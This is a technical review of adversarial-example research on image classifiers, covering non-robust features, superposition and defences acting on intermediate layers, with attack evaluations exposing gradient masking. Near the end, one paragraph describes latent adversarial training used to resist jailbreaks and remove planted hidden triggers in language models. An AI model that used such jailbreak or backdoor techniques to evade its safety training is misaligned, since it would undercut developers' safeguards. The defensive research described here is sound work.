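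Later papers have narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asked whether networks can learn good general representations from non-robust features alone. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the 2023 paper concluded that these features are shortcuts that help only when a network trains on labels. *Natural Jammers* also finds unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to misleading non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, and so are not arbitrary. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features as a separate class, called adversarial bugs.

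### What adversarially trained networks represent

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared the last intermediate layer of standard and adversarially trained networks. The outputs of this layer, written R(x), are all that the network uses to calculate its class scores. The test takes two random photographs, x₁ and x₂, and changes the first to make this distance as small as possible:

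‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

With a standard 50-layer network, the altered photograph still looked almost exactly like x₁, although its representation nearly matched that of x₂. Two pictures that no person would confuse can therefore have nearly identical representations in the layer that determines the network's answer. With an adversarially trained network, the altered photograph came to look like x₂, even for objects from classes that the network had never seen.

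Adversarial training affected how the representation responded even to changes much larger than the training budget. Engstrom and colleagues limited how much x₁ could change and measured how closely its representation could match that of x₂. A small change was enough for a close match in the standard network, but the robust network required a change much larger than its training budget.

They also changed images to raise a single output of this layer as far as possible. With the standard network, this usually produced patterns that meant nothing to people. With the robust network, it produced recognisable objects or textures, and raising a given output led to the same concept from different starting images. These comparisons rely mostly on people's judgement of pictures and concern only one layer. They show that robust networks use features closer to those that people see, but not that every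 output has a single meaning.

### How a small change grows from layer to layer

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured what happens to a perturbation on its way through a standard ImageNet network. If f_l(x) is the output of layer l for a clean image and x′ is the altered image, the relative change at that layer is

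E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where the bars mean the sum of absolute values. They averaged this over 30 adversarial images with a budget of 16/255, and compared these with images that had random noise. At the top layer, the adversarial images had changed far more than the noisy ones.

They had noticed the problem when they tried to clean adversarial images with a second network. At the same budget, this denoiser reduced pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but classification accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew at each layer until it was almost as large as it would have been without cleaning. A cruder denoiser left more than twice as much pixel error, 0.0360, but accuracy was 36.7%.

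Even modest growth per layer can produce this effect. If each layer increased the relative change by 20%, the change would be 38 times as large after 20 layers. A denoiser that removed five-eighths of the perturbation would delay this growth by only five or six layers. Random noise grows less because its effects partly cancel, as they do in a linear model.

When Liao and colleagues trained the denoiser to correct the network's class scores instead of the pixels, accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. They computed the adversarial images without accounting for the denoiser, so this figure does not measure robustness to an adaptive attack. The result does show that the size of a pixel perturbation does not reliably predict its effect on the network's output.

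*Discussion and Author Responses* measures each layer's stability by searching for the small perturbation that moves the layer's output furthest, then dividing this movement by the typical distance between two images at that layer. Every layer of a robust network was stable. In two older standard networks, the first few layers were almost as stable as the robust network's, but later layers were not.

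### Features that share dimensions

Neither non-robust features nor growth across layers explains why a particular perturbation works. In 2025 two groups developed a suggestion that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had made in 2022. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 outputs has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up part of the others:

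reading of feature j = aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Here aᵢ is how active feature i is, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions of length 1. Suppose the overlaps are 0.1 in size and a normal photograph fully activates five other features. Their effects partly cancel, so feature j typically appears to have an activity of about 0.2, which the network can ignore by setting a threshold. An attacker who activates 200 overlapping features by just 0.05 each, all with effects of the same sign, adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the apparent activity of feature j, making it appear fully active although it is absent from the image.

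Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using toy networks that compress 100 known features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature occurred, since networks pack rare features more tightly. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped temporarily when features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in a standard network as in a robust one. Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argued that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it.

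Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the perturbations themselves. Their toy network squeezes evidence for k classes through m dimensions with a matrix W, and compares the result with one weight vector w per class. The most effective ℓ2 attack from class s to class t is proportional to

Wᵀ (w_t − w_s)

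The perturbation therefore changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' directions, including classes unrelated to either. The perturbations PGD found closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

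The toy networks also suggest that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features in similar ways. Networks with different random starting weights arranged features differently when the features occurred independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred together in a fixed pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

### Evidence from image classifiers

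Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the scores of the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Narrowing the layer to two dimensions also lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. In a network without a narrow layer, strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions used, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Attacks still succeed on networks with little overlap in this last step, so they concluded that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Their main tests did not cover overlaps in earlier layers.

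In larger networks, researchers don't know the true features and have to estimate them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn to represent a layer's outputs as combinations of a few directions from a long list. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained ImageNet networks than on standard ones, as expected if the robust networks had less superposition. PGD examples also activated more directions than clean images did. In the last stage of an 18-layer network, the counts were 351 for PGD examples, 128 for FGSM examples and 126 for clean images.

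Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted the features in a layer from how evenly its activity is spread over the list. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −sum of pᵢ · log pᵢ )

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. F divided by the number of units in the layer measures superposition.

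With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%, but wide networks could still gain features. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Robustness therefore does not always require less superposition.

These measurements may not contradict those of Gorton and Lewis. Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks and smaller networks shift the effect towards fewer features. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is much harder than CIFAR-10 for a network of the same depth, so a reduction there would fit their pattern. But they warned that their counts depend on how well the autoencoder works and are more reliable as comparisons than as absolute numbers.

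### How superposition relates to the 2019 experiments

Gorton and Lewis accept the experiment with mislabelled images but interpret it differently. They suggest that a new network learns from the attacked images because the perturbations activate combinations of useful features that overlap with the target class. They did not test this explanation, which would require the new network to develop overlaps similar to those of the first. Stevinson and colleagues found that transformers with different starting weights arrange the classes similarly, although those networks had all trained on normal images.

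The explanations differ over what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to how the feature varies in the data compared with the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the answer. Both explanations can be partly right, because the data also influence how a network arranges its features. Nakkiran's examples would fit the superposition account if they exploit overlaps that other networks do not share, but nobody in the 2019 debate measured overlaps.

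### Observation and intervention

Observing a network's features can show where an attack acts and whether its pattern matches a theory's predictions, but not what makes the attack possible. Any perturbation that changes the network's answer must also change the outputs of its last layers, so the extra activity that Gorton and Lewis saw under PGD is also compatible with other theories. The pictures from robust networks can't isolate the cause either, because adversarial training changes many things about a network at once.

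Interventions give stronger evidence, but only about what the researcher changed. Ilyas and colleagues changed only the training images, and robustness changed with them, so the data must play a part. Nakkiran changed only the attack and showed that adversarial examples do not require useful features. Stevinson and colleagues added classes to the toy networks while keeping the number of dimensions fixed, and robust accuracy fell as the overlap increased.

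In full-size networks, researchers have so far mainly made a network robust and then estimated its superposition. This can show that robustness affects superposition, but not that superposition causes vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis said they had no way to control superposition in a real network. Stevinson and colleagues came closest to controlling it by using narrow layers, but these also reduce clean accuracy. Bereska and colleagues proposed designing networks that limit superposition directly and then measuring their robustness. Such a test would need to keep the data and clean accuracy the same and use attacks strong enough to rule out gradient masking.

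## Tests of defences that act on intermediate layers

Several groups have tried to make networks more robust by changing their intermediate layers. Most identified an effect that adversarial images have on a layer's outputs, designed a correction, and measured accuracy under attack. Measurement is the hardest step, because the new component can also weaken the attack used to test it.

### Filtering noise out of feature maps

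Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared the channels of a standard ImageNet network on clean and attacked photographs. In one example, the attack made the network label a digital clock as a space heater. On clean photographs, the channels they plotted were active mainly around meaningful parts of the picture. On attacked ones, they were also active in irrelevant regions. The team could see this noise but had no good way to compare its level between networks, because changing a network's design or training alters the scale of all its features.

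To remove the noise, they added a "denoising block" after each of four stages of the network. The version that worked best replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average of the features at every position j in the image:

yᵢ = (1/C) · sum over j of w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight w depends on how well the features at the two positions match, and C rescales the total. Averaging reduces noise but can blur useful detail. The block therefore passes the average through a small learned layer and adds the result to the original features. Without the learned layer, accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. When the team left out the original features, the network failed to train.

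Xie and colleagues trained the whole network on PGD examples with a budget of 16/255, four times the leaderboard's budget for ImageNet. The table gives results for a 152-layer network:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoising blocks | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The previous best result under ten-step PGD was 27.9%, for a different type of network. Most of the improvement came from large-scale adversarial training, since the network reached 52.5% without the blocks, and adding them raised this by about three points. Extra parameters do not explain the blocks' gain, because blocks with the learned layer but no filter did worse than blocks with any of the filters the team tried.

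It is less clear that the blocks work by removing noise. They also raised clean accuracy by three points, so the ratio of robust to clean accuracy rose only from 84% to 85% under ten steps of PGD and from 63% to 65% under 2,000 steps. The blocks may mainly help an adversarially trained network classify better in general. With standard training, they changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

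Each white-box attack also had to make the network predict a specific wrong class, picked at random from the other 999. An untargeted attack is easier because any error counts, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another. The networks' accuracy under an untargeted attack is therefore probably well below the figures in the table.

The blocks also helped against black-box attacks. A network with a block after every unit won a 2018 competition against 48 unknown attackers. Its accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up. An image counted as correct only if the network classified every attacker's version of it correctly. In the team's own test with five older attacks, four blocks raised accuracy from 43.1% to 46.4%. Filters that average only over neighbouring positions did no better in that test than blocks without a filter.

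### Training against changes to a hidden layer

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, looked for weak points inside adversarially trained networks. They cut a network at some layer and attacked the later part by changing the numbers it receives from the earlier part. They based the limit on these changes on how much ordinary adversarial images alter the numbers at that layer. On every dataset they tried, the later part was easier to fool than the whole network. Its accuracy generally fell as they moved the cut deeper, then recovered somewhat near the output.

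This weakness matters only if an attacker can exploit it by altering the input image. Someone attacking the later part of the network directly can change a layer's outputs in any way within the limit, but a real attacker can make only the changes that some slightly altered image causes. Kumari and colleagues built an attack that first finds a harmful change at a hidden layer and then searches for an image that produces it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 47.46% under this attack and 47.41% under ten-step PGD. Apparently, slightly altered images could not produce most of the harmful changes at the hidden layer.

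They nevertheless tried to remove the weakness, using a method they called latent adversarial training. It starts from an adversarially trained network and repeats these steps:

1. Attack a batch of images with PGD and compute the loss on the results.
2. Run the clean images as far as the chosen layer, attack that layer's outputs with PGD, and compute the loss after the remaining layers.
3. Update the weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

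This took only two extra passes through the data on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they gave the same network equal extra training with either ordinary PGD examples or random noise at the hidden layer. The last three columns show accuracy under PGD, with 8 steps for Restricted ImageNet, 40 for MNIST and 10 for the others.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, latent | PGD, ordinary | PGD, random noise | PGD, latent |
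|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 87.8% | 47.1% | 47.0% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 60.9% | 22.7% | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 91.9% | 91.7% | 54.6% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 91.8% | 89.9% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 94.2% |

The noise runs show that the gain depends on choosing harmful changes rather than arbitrary ones. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they are for the layer that worked best on each dataset.

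Most of the network's gain on CIFAR-10 remained under AutoAttack, a stronger test. RobustBench lists its accuracy under this attack as 49.12%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping and a higher weight decay later produced a larger gain, reaching 52.2% on a network of similar size.

*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) extends the perturbation of hidden layers to one-step training, where a second PGD attack would remove the speed advantage. Its method perturbs the image and the hidden layers together in a single step. In a small test with one robust and one fragile feature, a model trained with FGSM still relied on the fragile feature, while a model trained with the new method learned to use the robust one.

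### Feature scattering

Zhang and Wang's feature scattering creates training examples by pushing a batch's intermediate features away from their clean values, without using the labels. They reported 60.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255 and 90.0% on clean images, which would have been a large improvement on both measures. Accuracy was 69.0% under a plain PGD attack with 100 steps of fixed size, but 36.64% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore missed more than half of the images that the network gets wrong under AutoAttack.

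### Channels that adversarial images switch on

The channel methods of 2021 treat each channel as a unit, without looking at positions within it. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) averaged each channel over all positions to get one number per channel. They studied the 512 channels in the last intermediate layer of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found two differences between clean and attacked images.

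In a standard network, attacked images produced larger activations overall and activated the channels more evenly. Clean images of one class activated some channels often and others rarely. Attacked images activated many of the rarely used channels and activated some of the usual ones less strongly. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in activation size and made the pattern of activity more similar, but attacked images still activated about 150 channels that clean images of the class seldom used.

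Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) adds a small classifier to a layer, with one weight for each pair of channel and class. During training, CAS multiplies each channel by its weight for the true class. At test time the true class is unknown, so CAS uses the weights for the class that the small classifier predicts. Channels that matter little for that class then have less effect on later layers.

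In the first tests, adding CAS to ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.8% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.5% to 48.9%. The reweighting was essential, because adding the small classifier without it lowered accuracy under PGD to 44.2%.

CAS improved accuracy much more under other attacks, which is a reason for suspicion. Under NAttack, a black-box attack, accuracy was 45.1% without CAS and 83.3% with it. The best CAS network trained with MART had 69.9% accuracy under the C&W attack but only 48.5% under AutoAttack. CAS evidently made some attacks fail on images for which adversarial examples exist.

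AutoAttack is the fairest of the tests that Bai, Zeng and colleagues ran. They gave results for each network at its best point in training and at the end:

| Training method | Best, without CAS | Best, with CAS | End, without CAS | End, with CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.6% | 47.4% | 41.9% | 44.7% |
| TRADES | 48.3% | 48.4% | 47.5% | 48.4% |
| MART | 47.1% | 48.5% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

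They described the gains as real and substantial. At the best point in training, however, CAS added only 0.1 to 1.4 points.

### Attacks aimed at the added module

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tested CAS with an attack that can target the added classifiers as well as the final answer. It raises the loss

( final loss + β · average loss of the added classifiers ) / (1 + β)

and the attacker may choose any β. At β = 0 the attack considers only the final answer, and with a very large β it considers only the added classifiers. Yan and colleagues tried several values, including attacks on one module at a time, and reported the lowest accuracy.

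The accuracy of CAS under attack depended heavily on which part of the network was targeted. When 20-step PGD attacked only the final output, accuracy was 88.5%, higher than the network's clean accuracy of 86.7%. When the attack concentrated on the first CAS module, accuracy fell to 45.3%, below the 46.6% of the same network without CAS.

The design of CAS probably explains this. Its weights depend on which class the small classifier ranks first, and that choice changes abruptly, so an attacker can't use the gradient of the final loss to work out how to change it. But an attacker who fools the small classifier makes CAS strengthen the channels for the wrong class, and the later layers then usually give the wrong answer too.

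Bai, Zeng and colleagues had also attacked the module alone, but still measured a small benefit from CAS. The two teams trained their networks differently, which may explain why one found a small gain and the other a small loss.

### Masking channels by their relevance

Yan and colleagues thought that CAS did not reliably suppress the right channels. They defined a channel's relevance to a class as the rate at which the class's score rises when all of the channel's activations increase slightly. A channel with negative relevance counts as evidence against the class. In an adversarially trained network, attacked images still activated many such channels too strongly. The network's accuracy under attack was 69.0% for automobiles but only 16.7% for cats. The most active channels were mostly the most relevant ones for automobiles, but not for cats.

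Their method, called CIFS, computes a mask for each image in three steps. A small "probe" network first guesses the class from the layer's outputs. CIFS then calculates each channel's relevance gᵢ to the two classes with the highest scores. Finally, it multiplies channel i by

mᵢ = exp(gᵢ / T) / sum over all channels j of exp(gⱼ / T)

where T is a setting that they fixed at 1. If three channels have relevances of 2, 0.5 and −1, their masks are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, so the first channel dominates. They also tried a mask that acts more like a switch:

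mᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · gᵢ))

This gives about 1, 0.99 and 0.00005 for the same channels, so it removes the negative channel but treats the other two almost equally. Under 20-step PGD, the switch raised accuracy from 46.6% to 49.9%, and the first mask raised it to 51.2%.

The probe in CIFS is harder to exploit when it uses the top two classes instead of one. An attack that fools a network often leaves the true class in second place. Under PGD, the unmodified network ranked the true class first on 46.6% of images and in the top two on 71.7%. When CIFS used only the top class, fooling the probe was enough to fool the network, and accuracy was 47.2%. With two classes, the later layers corrected some of the probe's mistakes.

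The table compares the three versions of the 18-layer network. The PGD attacks had 100 steps and could target the added modules.

| Test | Unmodified | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, end of training | 84.6% | 86.7% | 83.9% |
| PGD, end of training | 44.7% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| AutoAttack, two of its attacks, end of training | 44.0% | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| PGD, best point in training | 49.5% | 45.7% | 49.8% |
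| PGD, trained with TRADES | 48.8% | Not tested | 43.7% |

The AutoAttack test used only two of the four attacks, one white-box and one black-box, on 2,000 images, so each figure has a sampling error of about one point. CIFS raised the same measure from 47.2% to 49.8% on a larger network and from 40.6% to 42.1% on SVHN.

The gain of four points under PGD nearly disappears when the networks are compared at their best point in training. On the larger network, the unmodified version scores 54.2% and CIFS 52.0%. CIFS therefore mainly prevents robust overfitting, which early stopping also does without extra computation. Yan and colleagues suggested that the mask reduces the network's capacity, which would explain both the smaller decline and the lower peak, but they acknowledged that they could not explain precisely why adjusting channels improves robustness. They also found that CIFS made a TRADES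 network less robust, though it improved one trained with friendly adversarial training by about four points.

### Using intermediate layers to attack

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) froze a defended network and trained a simple classifier on each layer's output. They then ran PGD against one of these classifiers, ignoring the network's final output. Several networks with high reported robustness also misclassified the resulting images, even when the attack targeted an early layer. Once an early layer extracts the wrong features, the later layers often cannot recover the right ones.

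Their full attack raises the loss of a weighted combination of two sets of class scores:

β · (final scores / σ₁) + (1 − β) · (intermediate scores / σ₂)

Each σ is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, one measured at the output and the other at the intermediate layer. Dividing by σ keeps the gradient from vanishing when a network is very confident. The attacker tries several values of β and drops the intermediate classifier once it has been fooled, so the remaining steps focus on the final answer. The step size shrinks steadily during the attack.

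The table compares the accuracy reported in each defence's paper with its accuracy under AutoAttack and LAFEAT. All results are on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data | 62.5% | 59.53% | 59.37% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 35.14% |
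| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |
| Prototype conformity loss | 32.32% | 0.28% | 0.03% |

The last method in the table trains intermediate layers to cluster each class's features around its own centre and keep the centres apart. Separating the features this way did not make the network robust, because an attacker could still move an image from one cluster to another.

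LAFEAT lowered accuracy by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on the networks trained with TRADES or with extra data. This agrees with what Kumari and colleagues found when they attacked through a hidden layer. Intermediate features improved the attack's speed more than its strength. Against TRADES, LAFEAT needed 15 steps to beat an AutoAttack component that ran for 100 steps from each of ten starting points.

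Yu and colleagues also tested whether strengthening the intermediate layers improves the defence. They trained two networks on seven-step PGD examples, and in one of them they also trained classifiers on the intermediate layers against the attack. Clean accuracy was 79.6% without this extra training and 83.5% with it. Robust accuracy rose from 41.2% to 41.5% under the attack that doesn't use intermediate features, and from 41.1% to 41.3% under the attack that does. Robustness differences of this size are common between runs of the same method, so the gain in clean accuracy is more convincing.

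### Combining the answers of many layers

An attack that changes a network's final answer can leave useful information in its earlier layers. *FACM* (2022) used this information to correct the network's output, and reported that this made networks with CIFS more robust. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan extended the idea by training classifiers on many layers of one network and giving it several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. They combined the answers by adjusting the scores so that no single layer could dominate, then taking a middle value for each class instead of the average.

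The reported accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, well above the best scores on RobustBench. Attacks on the network also produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of robustness.

Later that year, in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested the defence and found that its noise and its method of combining the answers both masked the gradients. Using standard techniques for adaptive attacks, they reduced its accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The earlier layers had withstood attacks not aimed at them, but an attacker can target all the layers at once.

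### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, which Sajjad Amini and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes a network after adversarial training is complete. For each channel it records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the training images produce. It then replaces every value a that is close to the mean:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

If μ is 0.4, σ is 0.2 and α is 0.25, every value between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.4. An attack that moves a value from 0.38 to 0.43 then has no effect on later layers. Amini and colleagues chose α small enough to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, on the assumption that values near the mean carry little information about the class.

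Inside the flat band the derivative is zero, as in thermometer encoding, so the gradient does not show an attacker that a slightly larger change would move the value out of the band. BPDA solves this by replacing the band with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, which is why MeanSparse's gains on RobustBench did not hold up under adaptive attacks.

### Latent adversarial training in language models

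Attacking hidden layers has a clearer purpose in language models, because text consists of separate tokens. An attacker cannot change a prompt by a small fraction the way PGD changes a pixel, and searching for harmful prompts during training is slow. Activations are continuous, so gradient steps work on them. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues used latent adversarial training to defend against failures that developers had not foreseen. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues then directed the attack towards particular harmful outputs. They reported that this training resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) better than a strong existing method that used far more computation. They also used it to remove hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a model. A limit on the size of activation changes is harder to interpret than a limit on pixel changes, because some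 activation changes may not correspond to any possible prompt.

### Whether researchers neglected intermediate layers

Yan and colleagues wrote that the link between robustness and abnormal activity in whole channels had received "scant attention". They cited several studies that corrected features at particular positions, and called CAS the most closely related work, so the remark does not apply to intermediate layers in general.

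Researchers have been interested in hidden layers since adversarial training began. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed them in 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues did the same the next year, but their best results never involved perturbing the last hidden layer. They argued that adversarial training helps only if the model can learn to resist the attack, and that a single layer after the perturbation has little capacity to do so. Liao and colleagues used high-level features to train their denoiser in 2017. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) has separate entries for denoising blocks and for fortified networks, an earlier method with a similar aim.

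At least three more studies appeared in 2019:

- *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) examined which activations attacks strengthen and weaken, and linked them to the image regions that identify a class.
- *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation* (2019) created adversarial examples by changing hidden features instead of pixels, and used them for further training.
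- Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, combined an adversarially trained network with a detector that compares an image's intermediate features with those of known examples.

Work on features has continued since 2021. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the similarities between images inside a network differ for clean and attacked images, and added a penalty for the difference. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) objected to scaling a whole channel by one factor and adjusted individual activations instead. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), Kim and colleagues raised another objection to CAS and CIFS, that non-robust features can still contain useful information. They therefore tried to correct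 these features instead of discarding them.

Feature-based methods made up between two and five of the 32 variants of adversarial training in the 2021 survey. Most research changed the loss, the data or the attack instead. No one appears to have studied why researchers made these choices, so the reasons have to be inferred from the results.

### Possible reasons for the limited attention

One possible reason is that the perturbation budget applies to the input. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value means the same thing for every network, which makes results easy to compare, but the meaning of a limit on a hidden layer depends on the scale of that layer's outputs. If a designer doubles those outputs and halves the weights that follow, the network gives the same answers, but a fixed change at that layer has half the effect. Kumari and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how far real attacks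 move each layer, but their limit still allowed changes that no permitted image can cause. These problems make it harder to train on hidden layers, but researchers can still test such a defence because the attacker can still change only the image.

The failure of earlier feature defences may also have discouraged researchers, but it cannot alone explain why this approach attracted less work than cleaning the input. Stochastic activation pruning, k-Winners-Take-All and the prototype method all act inside the network, and all fell to 0.2% accuracy or less under strong attacks, so reviewers had good reason to distrust the next proposal. But defences that clean the input failed just as badly in 2018, and researchers still returned to them when diffusion models appeared.

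The strongest reason is probably that the successful methods still need adversarial training and add little to it. Denoising blocks, latent adversarial training and CIFS all train on PGD examples. The two methods meant to give high robustness without such training, k-Winners-Take-All and the ensemble of layers, both failed when tested. The confirmed gains are a few points at most, and a researcher could gain about as much by changing the weight decay, averaging the weights or stopping training early. Those changes are simpler and add no new component that has to be tested against attacks.

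Ordinary adversarial training also changes the intermediate layers, even though its loss depends only on the final answer. Both channel studies found that it brings the activations of attacked images closer to those of clean ones. Engstrom and colleagues found that every layer of a robust network is stable. A method that acts directly on a layer can correct only the differences that remain after this training, and an attacker may be unable to exploit many of them. The gains could be larger where adversarial training corrects less, as in classes such as cats, where CIFS raised accuracy under PGD from 16.7% to 22.3%.
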